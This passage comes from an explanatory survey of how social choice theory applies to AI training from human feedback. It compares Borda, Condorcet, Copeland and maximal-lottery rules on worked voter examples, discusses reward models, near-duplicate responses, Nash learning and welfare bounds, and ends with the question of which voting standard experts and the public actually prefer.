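Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest choosing the voting rule after training. Developers could train a model to predict the vote share for any pair of responses, instead of a score for each response, and then apply a voting rule to the predictions. Borda, Copeland and minimax need only these shares. Plurality needs more information, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only rule based on points for each place that can be computed from the shares alone.

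### Which responses enter the comparison

The analysis so far assumes that every pair of responses appears equally often. In practice, developers draw the responses from a language model that produces some of them far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues therefore define the Borda score of a response as the probability that a labeller prefers it to another response drawn from the same model. The theorem still holds, so the ranking depends on the language model as well as on the labellers.

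In the five-voter example, let x, y and z be the shares of X, Y and Z among the sampled responses, and count a response as winning half its comparisons with itself. Then

- X's score is 0.5x + 0.6y + 0.6z,
- Y's score is 0.4x + 0.5y + z.

Y scores higher exactly when z is more than one fifth. With equal shares, z is one third and Y comes first. If developers filter out weak responses before collecting comparisons, so that Z makes up 10% of the sample, X comes first, although no labeller has changed their mind. The same could happen without filtering, as language models improve and produce fewer responses like Z.

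If developers choose pairs in some other way, the scores may not follow any version of the Borda count. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a majority cycle to show how much the scores depend on which pairs are compared. In the three-voter cycle, two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, the Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly by placing A above B and B above C by the same gap, log 2. It then predicts that 80% of voters prefer A to C, but only 33% do. Leaving out a different pair would put B or C first.

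A second mismatch can arise between the source of the compared responses and the model that developers then train. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyses how this affects average usefulness to a varied population. RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful as the best possible one if the two distributions match. A mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The dependence on sampling is therefore a reason to track where the compared responses come from, but it doesn't necessarily mean the results are poor.

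### One network for all responses

A real reward model is a single network that scores every response to every prompt, so it can score responses that no labeller has seen. But changing the network to fit one comparison also changes its scores for other responses. Because the scores can't be adjusted separately, the theorem no longer applies.

A simple reward model shows why. Suppose it scores responses only by their formality, which is 1 for X, 0 for Y and −1 for Z, and that the score is θ times the formality. Y's score is then midway between the other two for any θ, so the model can't produce the Borda order Y, X, Z. The loss is smallest at θ ≈ 0.58, which ranks the responses X, Y, Z. The Condorcet winner, X, comes first only because the model is restricted to this feature, and without that restriction, training on the same votes would put Y first.

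If each response's score can vary freely, the fitted model has to match every response's Borda total. A linear model like this one only has to match the sum of the totals after each is multiplied by its response's feature value. For the five voters, that sum is 1.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. The fitted model also gives 0.8, but it predicts totals of 1.4 for X, 1.0 for Y and 0.6 for Z, when the actual totals are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every labeller prefers the other.

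A large network can fit far more functions than a model with a single feature, so it may come much closer to Borda. How close depends on the network and the data, and the theorem doesn't quantify it. Labellers have also judged only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, often once each, whereas a voting rule starts from complete ballots. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes such differences and discusses how they affect well-known results about voting.

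### Near-duplicate responses

The number of copies matters especially for generated text. A language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each repeated with different wording, order or padding. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect. The number of paraphrases in the data reflects how the model writes and how developers filter its output much more than it reflects what people prefer.

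In the five-voter example, if the sample contains one copy of each response, Z makes up a third of it. Adding three paraphrases of Y, which labellers judge exactly as they judge Y, reduces Z's share to a sixth. This is below the threshold of one fifth, so X overtakes Y. Adding three paraphrases of X instead would have the same effect, because the order of X and Y depends on how often the compared responses include Z, which Y beats unanimously.

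Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that rules this out. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one

- gives the two responses scores within δ of each other, and
- changes the score of every earlier response by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the data reflect the population's true vote shares before and after the addition. It is stricter than the usual requirement about clones in elections because it applies to all the scores rather than only to the winner.

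Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense. The same failure appears in the five-voter example, where adding three paraphrases turns Y's lead of 0.305 into a deficit. At least one of the additions must therefore shift the gap by more than 0.1, however close the paraphrases are to Y.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives each response a weight and multiplies each pair's term in the loss by the weights of both responses. They represent every possible response as a point in a space, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. In their example, the space is a unit square, and three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third at (0.9, 1) gives the new response 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. Their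 combined weight is 0.42, close to the original 0.375, and the difference shrinks to zero as the duplicate moves closer. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates if people's preferences change smoothly from one point to another.

The weighted fit still ranks responses by a kind of Borda score, in which a win over a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. The threshold for the five voters applies again, with weights in place of shares. Y comes first if Z's weight is more than one fifth, and X comes first if it is less. Paraphrases can no longer change the result, but it can still depend on how developers turn text into points, how they measure distance and how far they extend the space. For example, adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a response but may barely move its point. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee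 as relative to a fixed geometry.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art had the highest after they added near-duplicates. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. They present this as a single constructed case that does not show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. The test goes beyond the theory in one respect, because the proofs assume plenty of data on every pair and here each description appeared in only one comparison.

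### What agreement with a reward model tests

Researchers who propose a new way to aggregate feedback may check it against a standard reward model. If the reward model's training labels keep the minority's votes, this test compares the method with an approximation of the Borda count over the responses in the data. A Condorcet-consistent method should then fail on profiles like the five-voter example, where picking X would count as an error. If the model's developers used majority labels, the test compares the method with an approximation of Copeland, and picking Y would be the error. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people labelled each pair, how the developers handled disagreements and where the responses came from.

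Testing a method on new comparisons instead of a reward model favors another voting rule, Kemeny's, under certain conditions. If the score is the share of new votes that a ranking predicts correctly, and every pair is equally common, the Kemeny ranking scores highest. For the five voters, that ranking is X, Y, Z, which predicts 73% of the votes correctly. The fitted reward model's ranking, Y, X, Z, predicts 67%, even though the model's scores minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on the same votes.

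## What happens when AI training methods are held to the Condorcet standard?

Standard RLHF fails the Condorcet standard in the five-voter example, where the fitted scores follow the Borda count and put Y above X. Since 2024, some researchers have looked for training methods that pass. Others have asked whether the failure matters, given how developers collect labels and what they want the trained model to do.

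### Majorities and unanimity in a linear reward model

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, hold reward learning to two requirements:

- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking of the responses agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return that ranking.
- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one response to another, the method must rank it higher.

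Pairwise majority consistency extends Condorcet's principle from the winner to the whole ranking. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return it. In the five-voter example, that ranking is X, Y, Z. The requirement doesn't apply when the majorities contain a cycle, even if a Condorcet winner beats every member of that cycle. Pareto optimality is much weaker. It requires only that a method rank one response above another when every voter prefers it, and the Borda count, the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule all satisfy it. A reward model that can give each response any score satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency.

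Ge and colleagues study a more restricted reward model. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights. A reward model works this way if developers freeze a pretrained language model and train a single layer on top of it. Ge and colleagues assume that each voter also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features. The reward model could then reproduce any one voter's ranking exactly, so any failure must come from combining the voters.

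Training provably fails both requirements for a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. A small example, similar in approach to the proof, has five voters and four responses. Three voters weight the two features 1 and 2, and the other two voters weight them −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
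| A | 2, 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.01 | −0.0007 |

The fitted model ranks C above D, even though all five voters prefer D to C. The model also violates majority consistency, because the ranking that three of the voters share (A, B, D, C) agrees with every majority and the model's ranking differs from it.

The fit goes wrong because the model has only two weights to fit six comparisons. The votes comparing A and B with C and D involve large differences in features, and they pull the weights to about 0.18 and 0.14. With those weights, D loses 0.0018 relative to C on the first feature and gains only 0.0011 on the second, so D scores below C. The unanimous vote for D hardly affects the weights because C and D are so similar that a small change in the weights barely changes the gap between their scores. If the model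 could score each response separately, it would raise D's score.

C and D are almost the same response, so reversing them harms the voters very little. The proof by Ge and colleagues also relies on near-copies. It shows that the standard method is not guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences, but it does not show that trained reward models often reverse important ones.

### A linear rule that passes

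Training on majority labels instead of individual votes restores pairwise majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method can satisfy Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each majority, and so treats a 5–0 vote the same as a 3–2 vote. Their proof uses majorities that form a ranking no set of weights can produce, so the method has to reverse at least one of them. For any ranking the method returns, there is a set of voters who produce the same majorities but unanimously prefer the opposite order for some pair.

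Their proposal, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, therefore uses unanimous votes as well as majorities. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it puts the one with the most majority wins in first place. It then fills each lower place in the same way, given the places already filled. In the example above, A has three majority wins, B two, D one and C none. The three voters' weights produce that order, so the rule returns A, B, D, C.

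The rule meets both requirements. It also puts a response first whenever more than half the voters do, and moving the winning response up a voter's ranking never makes it lose. It is reasonably fast, because the number of linear programs to solve grows with the square of the number of responses. Its weakness is the data it needs, since one careless label can turn a unanimous preference into a majority one, and developers see only a sample of the votes. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms RLHF. They also show that adapting an existing rule can fail, because the Kemeny rule violates Pareto optimality when it has to choose among the rankings that a linear model can produce.

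### Larger reward models and better-spread data

Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether the extra flexibility removes the problem. Their voters are principles instead of people, and each principle, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, ranks the responses. Some developers do use written principles to guide comparisons. Unanimity is also more realistic in this setting, since three principles may well agree where thousands of people would not. A Pareto violation then means that one response gets a lower reward than another despite being better on every principle.

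They prove that both failures persist if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree d in the features. Their example needs only two features and three voters, but d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They start with two responses that have identical features and work out the scores that would minimise the loss if the model could score every response freely. They then choose the other responses' features so that a linear formula gives exactly those scores, and include enough responses that no other polynomial of degree d does, so allowing a higher degree doesn't help. Finally, they slightly change the features of one of the two identical responses, in a direction that every voter likes and the formula penalises.

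A similar argument covers neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given suitable limits on the size of the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy state this result only for Pareto optimality, but their example also violates majority consistency, because two of its three voters share the same ranking and the network contradicts it.

These proofs fix the size of the model first and then choose data on which it fails. A larger network might handle the same data without error, so the theorems do not establish how often a network of realistic size would fail on ordinary data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

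Changing the data works better. A comparison between two responses has a direction and a length in the space of features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two voters' weight vectors point in different directions, then a linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality for every possible pair of responses, including pairs that no one compared. With such data, each voter's share of the loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the voter's own. If the fitted vector contradicted a unanimous preference, turning it towards that preference would bring it closer to every voter's vector and reduce the loss, so it could not have been the best fit.

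Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary, as a further counterexample shows. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each comparison. Achieving even coverage is much harder, because language models represent text with thousands of features, and nobody has worked out how much data it would take to get close enough to the ideal.

Majority consistency can still fail with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, echoing the old objection to letting a narrow majority decide everything. Suppose two groups have different weights. Majority consistency requires the reward model to adopt only the first group's weights if that group has 51% of the votes, and only the second group's if the first group's share falls to 49%. Minimising a loss can produce weights in between, which Hollender and Kraiczy think many developers would prefer.

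### Choosing a lottery instead of a score

Scores always put the responses in order, so no set of scores can represent a majority cycle. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing at random, with probabilities that come from a two-player game. Each player secretly picks an option. If the first picks a and the second picks b, the first player's payoff is the majority margin,

M(a, b) = n(a, b) − n(b, a),

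and the second player's is the negative of that. A lottery with probabilities p is maximal if, for every option b,

Σ p(a) M(a, b) ≥ 0.

A player who follows the lottery does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. At least one such lottery always exists, and linear programming finds one quickly when the options are few enough to list.

In the five-voter example, X has a margin of 1 over both Y and Z. Any lottery that sometimes picks Y or Z loses to X on average, so the maximal lottery always picks X. Y's margin of 5 over Z, which makes Y the Borda winner, doesn't change this result. The same argument applies whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

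In the symmetrical three-voter cycle, the lottery gives each option a probability of one third. In Condorcet's 60-voter example, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. In a cycle of three, an option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 24/40 = 60%, B gets 10/40 = 25% and C gets 6/40 = 15%. Against an opponent who always picks A, for example, the lottery breaks even, losing an average of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 votes through B and gaining 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 through C. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule both choose B, but the lottery picks B only a quarter of the time because B's large margin over C raises A's probability instead of B's.

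Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another. They then train the language model to produce responses that people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. With n voters, the probability that a random voter prefers a to b is ½ + M(a, b)/(2n), so the two games have the same solution. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves this and shows that it still holds if people who are indifferent pick at random.

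The match is only approximate in practice. Nobody can list every possible response, so developers have to train the language model against its own outputs, and they usually penalise it for moving far from its starting point. One advantage of maximal lotteries over standard reward models is that adding exact copies of a response cannot change the probabilities of the others. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is not true of paraphrases, because a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original.

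### An experiment with three colours

*Jackpot!* compares the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompt asks for the model's favourite colour out of red, green and blue. The researchers created the data by sampling a pair of colours and a member of an imaginary population, recording which colour that person preferred, and repeating this 2,048 times. They trained one copy of Gemma as a reward model and used it to train a second copy by standard RLHF. They trained a third by self-play, using the method from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

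| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five voters, with blue as X, red as Y and green as Z | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same voters without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| A three-voter cycle | One colour almost always (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows reproduce the effect of removing a losing option. In the third row, the three colours have equal support, so any difference in their fitted scores comes from chance in the data or the training. Even if that difference is tiny, RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model then trains the model to pick the highest-scoring colour almost every time.

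The experiment confirms that both algorithms follow the theory when there are three possible answers. It doesn't test the harder part of Nash learning, which is predicting preferences between responses that nobody has compared. The self-play model looked up the share of votes for each pair of colours in the data instead of using a learned predictor. The researchers also made 10% of each training batch a uniform sample of the three colours, so that the model kept trying all of them. A developer can't do that with every possible answer to an open-ended question.

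### One label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic tests, and answer that it passes them on the data developers use. When only one person labels each pair, the Borda and Copeland totals are identical, so a reward model that can score each response freely satisfies Condorcet's principle on those labels. Xiao and colleagues prove that the model also returns the majority ranking if there is one.

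This requires a label for every pair. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 account of its procedure, in which labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. But if one person ranks all the responses, the labels cannot form a cycle, and their Condorcet winner is that person's favourite. The Borda count would pick it too, so passing the test in this case does not show how RLHF settles disagreements.

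When different people label different pairs, the labels can reflect disagreement between them. If one of the five voters, chosen at random, ranks all three responses, X comes first 60% of the time and Y 40%. If a new voter is drawn for each pair, Y comes first more often than X, as the earlier calculation showed, even though the reward model is consistent with the labels in both cases.

Some developers collect several labels per pair instead of one and keep only the majority vote, which leads to the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues also consider this case, and offer the rule's Condorcet consistency as a justification for the practice. Neither this argument nor the earlier one covers a reward model whose shared weights tie its scores together.

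Xiao and colleagues have therefore shown that RLHF can match the preferences in its own labels, which is a weaker result than matching the preferences of the population. RLHF's success also has a simpler possible explanation. If labellers agree on most comparisons, the Borda and Condorcet winners will usually be the same response.

### Cycles among many responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that disagreement is a serious problem for every reward model, whatever its loss function. If there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. They then calculate how the probability of a cycle changes as the number of responses grows.

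With three responses, cycles are uncommon. When the shares of the six possible rankings were drawn at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. With many responses and at least three labellers, a cycle is almost certain. The chance of avoiding one shrinks exponentially with the number of responses, both when all rankings are equally likely and under the Luce model, provided the largest weight in that model is no more than a fixed multiple of the smallest. In the Luce model, a labeller fills in a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight.

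A cycle among a few mediocre responses doesn't prevent another response from beating them all, so Liu and colleagues also calculate the chance of a Condorcet winner. With N responses and m labellers, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to

N^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three labellers this is 1/√N, so going from 100 responses to 10,000 makes a Condorcet winner about 10 times less likely. With five labellers it becomes about 22 times less likely.

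These results describe small panels of labellers more than disagreement in the population. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which never produces a cycle. If the weights differ, the response with the largest weight is the population's Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem arise because three or five people are a noisy sample, and a large enough panel would remove them. The limit on the weights also means that responses nearly competitive with the best keep arriving, whereas many responses from a real language model are plainly worse.

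Real preferences could contain cycles that no amount of sampling would remove, but none of the alignment papers discussed here measures how often such cycles occur in people's judgments of AI responses. As evidence that cycles occur in real data, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study, which long predates today's chatbots. Standard preference datasets are poorly suited to measuring this. If only one person labels each pair, we can't tell from the data which response a majority would prefer, and a cycle is impossible if a prompt has only two responses.

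However, a language model may not need a single best response. *Jackpot!* gives the example of summarising the French Revolution. Probably no summary beats all the others, but there is always a smallest set whose members each beat every summary outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning in its ideal form picks only from this set. This guarantee is useful if the set contains a few dozen good summaries, but weak if a long cycle puts most of the possible responses in the set.

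### How much average welfare is at stake

A method can pass a majority test without making people better off. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers.

Gölz and colleagues give each person their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and assume that people answer comparisons with some randomness. Someone whose utilities for two responses differ by g picks the one with higher utility with probability 1/(1 + e^−(βg)). They call β the temperature, although a higher β makes answers less random. At the maximum difference of 1, the person picks the higher-utility response 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. This β describes people's answers, not how hard developers optimise the language model.

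The table gives the distortion for large β. The first column is for training that can move the language model any distance from its starting point. The second is for training that limits this distance, and it uses the best model within that limit for comparison.

| | No limit on change | Limited change |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
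| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

No method that sees one comparison per person can therefore have a better worst case than Nash learning. RLHF's worst case is only slightly worse when there is no limit on how far training can change the model. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* uses a closely related model and gives a more recent bound for the Borda count. This bound is exactly twice the minimum that Gölz and colleagues prove for any method. At β = 5, the Borda bound is 5.1 and the minimum is 2.5.

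The limit on change makes a much larger difference. Under this limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. These are worst cases, and *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* found that the loss stays moderate unless the compared responses come from a very different source than the model being trained. Nash learning's guarantee holds regardless of where the compared responses come from.

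Nash learning is based on majorities, which ignore how strongly people feel, but it still does well on welfare because people's answers are partly random. Suppose the three voters who rank X first value X at 1, Y at 0.9 and Z at 0, while the other two value Y at 1, Z at 0.5 and X at 0. At β = 5, each of the three picks X over Y only 62% of the time, because they barely care which wins, and the other two almost always pick Y. Y therefore gets about 62% of the votes against X and becomes the Condorcet winner, which also gives higher total welfare. At β = 50, the three pick X 99% of the time, so X wins with about 60% of the votes and Nash learning chooses the worse response. At that β, its guarantee has weakened to a factor of about 25.

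### What the minority gets

If a Condorcet winner exists, an ideal Nash-trained model gives that response every time. In the five-voter example, it always answers X, which two voters rank last. Liu and colleagues say that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, but this applies only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, the probabilities don't match the groups' sizes. Among Condorcet's 60 voters, 23 put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first, but the maximal lottery gives A 60% and C 15%.

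Xiao and colleagues propose that a language model's responses should instead reflect the mix of preferences in the population. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, the model should give the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. They show that RLHF achieves this when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but not in general.

*Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a method with a similar aim that uses pairwise votes. These votes don't reveal what share of people rank each response first, but they set an upper limit on it. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival, so the share who rank it first can't exceed its lowest vote share against any rival. The method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. For the five voters, the limits are 0.6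 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0 for Z.

| | Five voters | Condorcet's 60 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of first places | X 60%, Y 40% | A 38.3%, B 31.7%, C 30.0% |
| Proportional method | X 60%, Y 40% | A 35.7%, B 38.6%, C 25.7% |
| Maximal lottery | X 100% | A 60%, B 25%, C 15% |

The proportional method matches the voters' first places exactly in the five-voter example and comes much closer than the maximal lottery in the 60-voter one. But it violates Condorcet's principle, because it answers Y 40% of the time although a majority prefers X. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards the response with the highest limit. A Condorcet winner always has the highest limit, because its limit is above one half and every other response loses to it and so has a limit below one half. At the setting's extreme, the method returns the Condorcet winner every time. At weaker settings,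 it follows the majority's preference less closely in exchange for being more proportional.

Proportional answers can give fewer people their first choice. If each of the five voters asks the question, a model that always answers X gives 60% of them their first choice. A model that answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time gives only 52% of them their first choice on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but the minority's chance of getting its first choice rises from zero to 40%. That may be a fair exchange for a question about taste or politics, but it is much harder to defend if Y contains a factual error or dangerous advice, because the model would then repeat it in two answers out of five.

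## What goes wrong when one rule is made the sole standard, and what can be done instead?

If two of five voters want Y, a proportional method selects Y two times out of five. A test of Condorcet efficiency would count each of those selections as an error, although the method is designed to produce them.

### Methods with a different aim

The same thing happens to methods that are random by design. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. A random voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, and the losing ball gets the winner's label. Occasionally a random ball gets a random label, because otherwise all options but one would eventually disappear permanently. In the long run, the voters' picks approximate a maximal lottery, which for Condorcet's 60 voters chooses the Borda winner a quarter of the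 time. A researcher who took the Borda winner as the standard would mark about three-quarters of the picks wrong.

Methods that account for the strength of voters' preferences can fail both standards at once. In *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, Laslier (2011) considers a population in which 49% strongly prefer A to B and 51% slightly prefer B to A, and thinks A is the better collective choice. Range voting, in which voters grade the options and the highest average wins, can choose A. If 49 voters give A 100 and B 0, and 51 voters give A 50 and B 60, A averages 74.5 and B 30.6. With only two options, Borda and Condorcet both reduce to majority rule and choose B, so testing a method against both is no better than testing it against one.

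Some theorists would still call A an error, and Laslier prints their statements. Plassmann argues that a minority with strong feelings should be able, before the vote, to persuade people who hardly care, and that if it can't, the difference in intensity is probably smaller than it looks. Felsenthal thinks nobody can meaningfully compare strength of preference between people. Either argument would justify marking range voting wrong here, but the score contains neither, so a researcher has to make the argument separately.

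### Perfect scores that prove little

Every Condorcet-consistent method has a Condorcet efficiency of 100% by definition. Suppose a test uses the five-voter example and nine profiles on which the Borda and Condorcet winners are the same. The Copeland rule picks the Condorcet winner in all ten profiles, and the Borda count picks it in nine. If the Borda winner is the standard instead, Borda scores 10 and Copeland 9. Neither result shows which rule is better, since each follows from the choice of standard. The score is informative only for methods whose definitions do not determine it, such as instant runoff or a trained network.

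Condorcet efficiency also can't be used to distinguish between Condorcet-consistent methods, as the test of BallotRank showed, even if one of them handles cycles badly. For example, suppose three voters rank four options A, B, C, D; B, C, A, D; and C, A, B, D. The first three options form a majority cycle, and every voter ranks D last. A method that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option with the lowest Borda score, would pick D and still have a Condorcet efficiency of 100%.

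### Tuning, and the list of options

A researcher who keeps adjusting a method until it passes a test learns less from the final pass. BallotRank's inventors, for example, dropped one variant because it missed Condorcet winners. Suppose someone tests 20 variants on 100 profiles, and each variant would find the Condorcet winner 90% of the time in the long run, with errors independent of the other variants'. The best of the 20 will typically score about 95% by chance, and its score should fall back to about 90% on fresh profiles.

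Changing the list of options can change the verdict on a method even if the method stays the same. A method that picks X for the five voters fails the Borda test while Z is on the list and passes once Z withdraws. The Condorcet standard has a similar weakness when there is a cycle. In the three-voter cycle of A, B and C, no option beats both of the others, so the test can't fault a method that picks B. If C is removed, A beats B by 2 to 1, and picking B counts as an error. Whoever draws up the options therefore has some control over how methods score.

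### What voting theorists chose

Perhaps experts could say which standard is right. At the end of a workshop in Normandy in 2010, 22 specialists in voting procedures voted on the best rule for electing the mayor of their town. They used approval voting, in which each voter approves as many options as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. The participants had nominated 18 rules, and on average each approved 3.55 of them. These are some of the tallies that Laslier reports:

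| Rule | Approvals from 22 voters |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Instant runoff | 10 |
| Copeland | 9 |
| Kemeny | 8 |
| Minimax | 5 |
| Borda | 4 |
| Black | 3 |
| Nanson | 2 |
| Plurality | 0 |

Four people approved both Copeland and Kemeny, so 13 of the 22 approved at least one of them, against 4 for Borda. This suggests a clear preference for Condorcet methods, but the written statements show that support for these methods did not always rest on Condorcet's principle. Felsenthal approved Copeland and Kemeny on principle. Laslier rejects Condorcet's principle as a norm but considers Condorcet methods advisable in practice unless a society is split in two. Nurmi puts Nanson and Kemeny first, partly because they resist insincere voting, and is "not much moved" by their Condorcet consistency. Salles approved Borda because it partly registers intensity of preference.

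The vote was also improvised, and Laslier concedes that some participants pictured a large electorate and others a town council. Several chose rules that the public could easily understand. Simplicity matters for electing a mayor, but a reference rule in a simulation doesn't have to be easy to explain or hard to manipulate. The tallies are better evidence against plurality than for any particular standard.

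### What the public chose

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, asked people without training in the subject to choose outcomes instead of rules. In their main experiment, 405 Swiss students each acted as a planner for groups of five online workers. Each option was a complete assignment of five tasks, such as labelling images and transcribing audio, to the workers. The planners saw how the workers ranked three assignments, each shown only as a geometric symbol so that the planners could not substitute their own opinions of the tasks. One planner in four had a real group but did not know which set of rankings belonged to it.

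The five-voter example was one of the 17 three-option profiles. In it, 86% of the planners chose Y, the Borda winner, and 13% chose X, the Condorcet winner.

That is strong evidence against Condorcet as a description of what these people wanted, but weaker evidence for Borda, because any points system that makes second place worth more than a third of first place also chooses Y. Borda can be distinguished from rules that favour compromise even more by using a different profile, in which two workers rank A, B, C and three rank C, B, A. C beats both rivals by 3 to 2 and also wins the Borda count, with 6 points to B's 5 and A's 4. Yet 61% of the planners chose B, which all five workers put second, and only 38% chose C. A method that reproduced the planners' majority choice would therefore fail both standards.

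Ambuehl and Bernheim then matched each planner to the rule that best fitted all 17 of the planner's choices. More than 60% fitted a points system in which second place is worth more than half as much as first place, and fewer than 5% fitted the Condorcet rule. Allowing for every way of handling cycles raised the Condorcet share to 10.6%. The fit was good, with 42% of planners following their assigned rule on every profile. Results were similar in samples of 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who decided which charity should receive a donation. Only 8.0% of the Americans and 5.8% of the Swedes picked the Condorcet winner in both profiles designed to distinguish the Condorcet rule from points systems.

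The planners' choices also depended on which options were listed. In one profile, one worker ranks A > B > C, another ranks A > C > B, and three rank B > A > C.

| What the planners could choose and see | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| All three options | 63.0% | 36.5% |
| C unavailable, but still shown in the rankings | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| C unavailable and missing from the rankings | 0.7% | 99.3% |

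Almost everyone followed the majority when shown two options, but most went against it when shown three. They seem to have taken C's position as a sign of how strongly each worker felt about A and B, the inference Maskin defends.

Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that most people do not accept Condorcet efficiency as a norm. Their experiment supports this for judging outcomes when the planner knows everyone's honest ranking, but it doesn't show which procedure the same people would want for an election, where voters can exaggerate. The 2024 revision, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, adds that the principles that make manipulation difficult produce outcomes people find unappealing. The theorists and the planners may therefore disagree less than their choices suggest, since the theorists were picking a procedure for real elections.

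### A rule for choosing the rule

Asking a group which rule is best requires a rule for combining the answers. In Normandy, approval voting won a vote held by approval voting. Zwicker had suggested the method expecting the group to split over it, but nobody objected. He then approved a long list of rules, partly because this was the best way to make plurality look bad. Tideman thought approval voting was a reasonable way to gauge support, but for a collective judgment he would have wanted rankings and direct paired comparisons. Machover chose among the rules by the principle of majority rule, so he approved only Condorcet-consistent ones. Each of these positions needs further justification, and voting on them would again require choosing a rule.

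The regress can stop at the first step. Suppose the five voters care only about who wins and must choose between the Borda count and a Condorcet-consistent method. The three who want X favour the Condorcet method, and the two who want Y favour Borda. With only these two options, both rules select the Condorcet method by 3 to 2. The same happens whenever the two winners differ, because a majority always prefers the Condorcet winner to the Borda winner.

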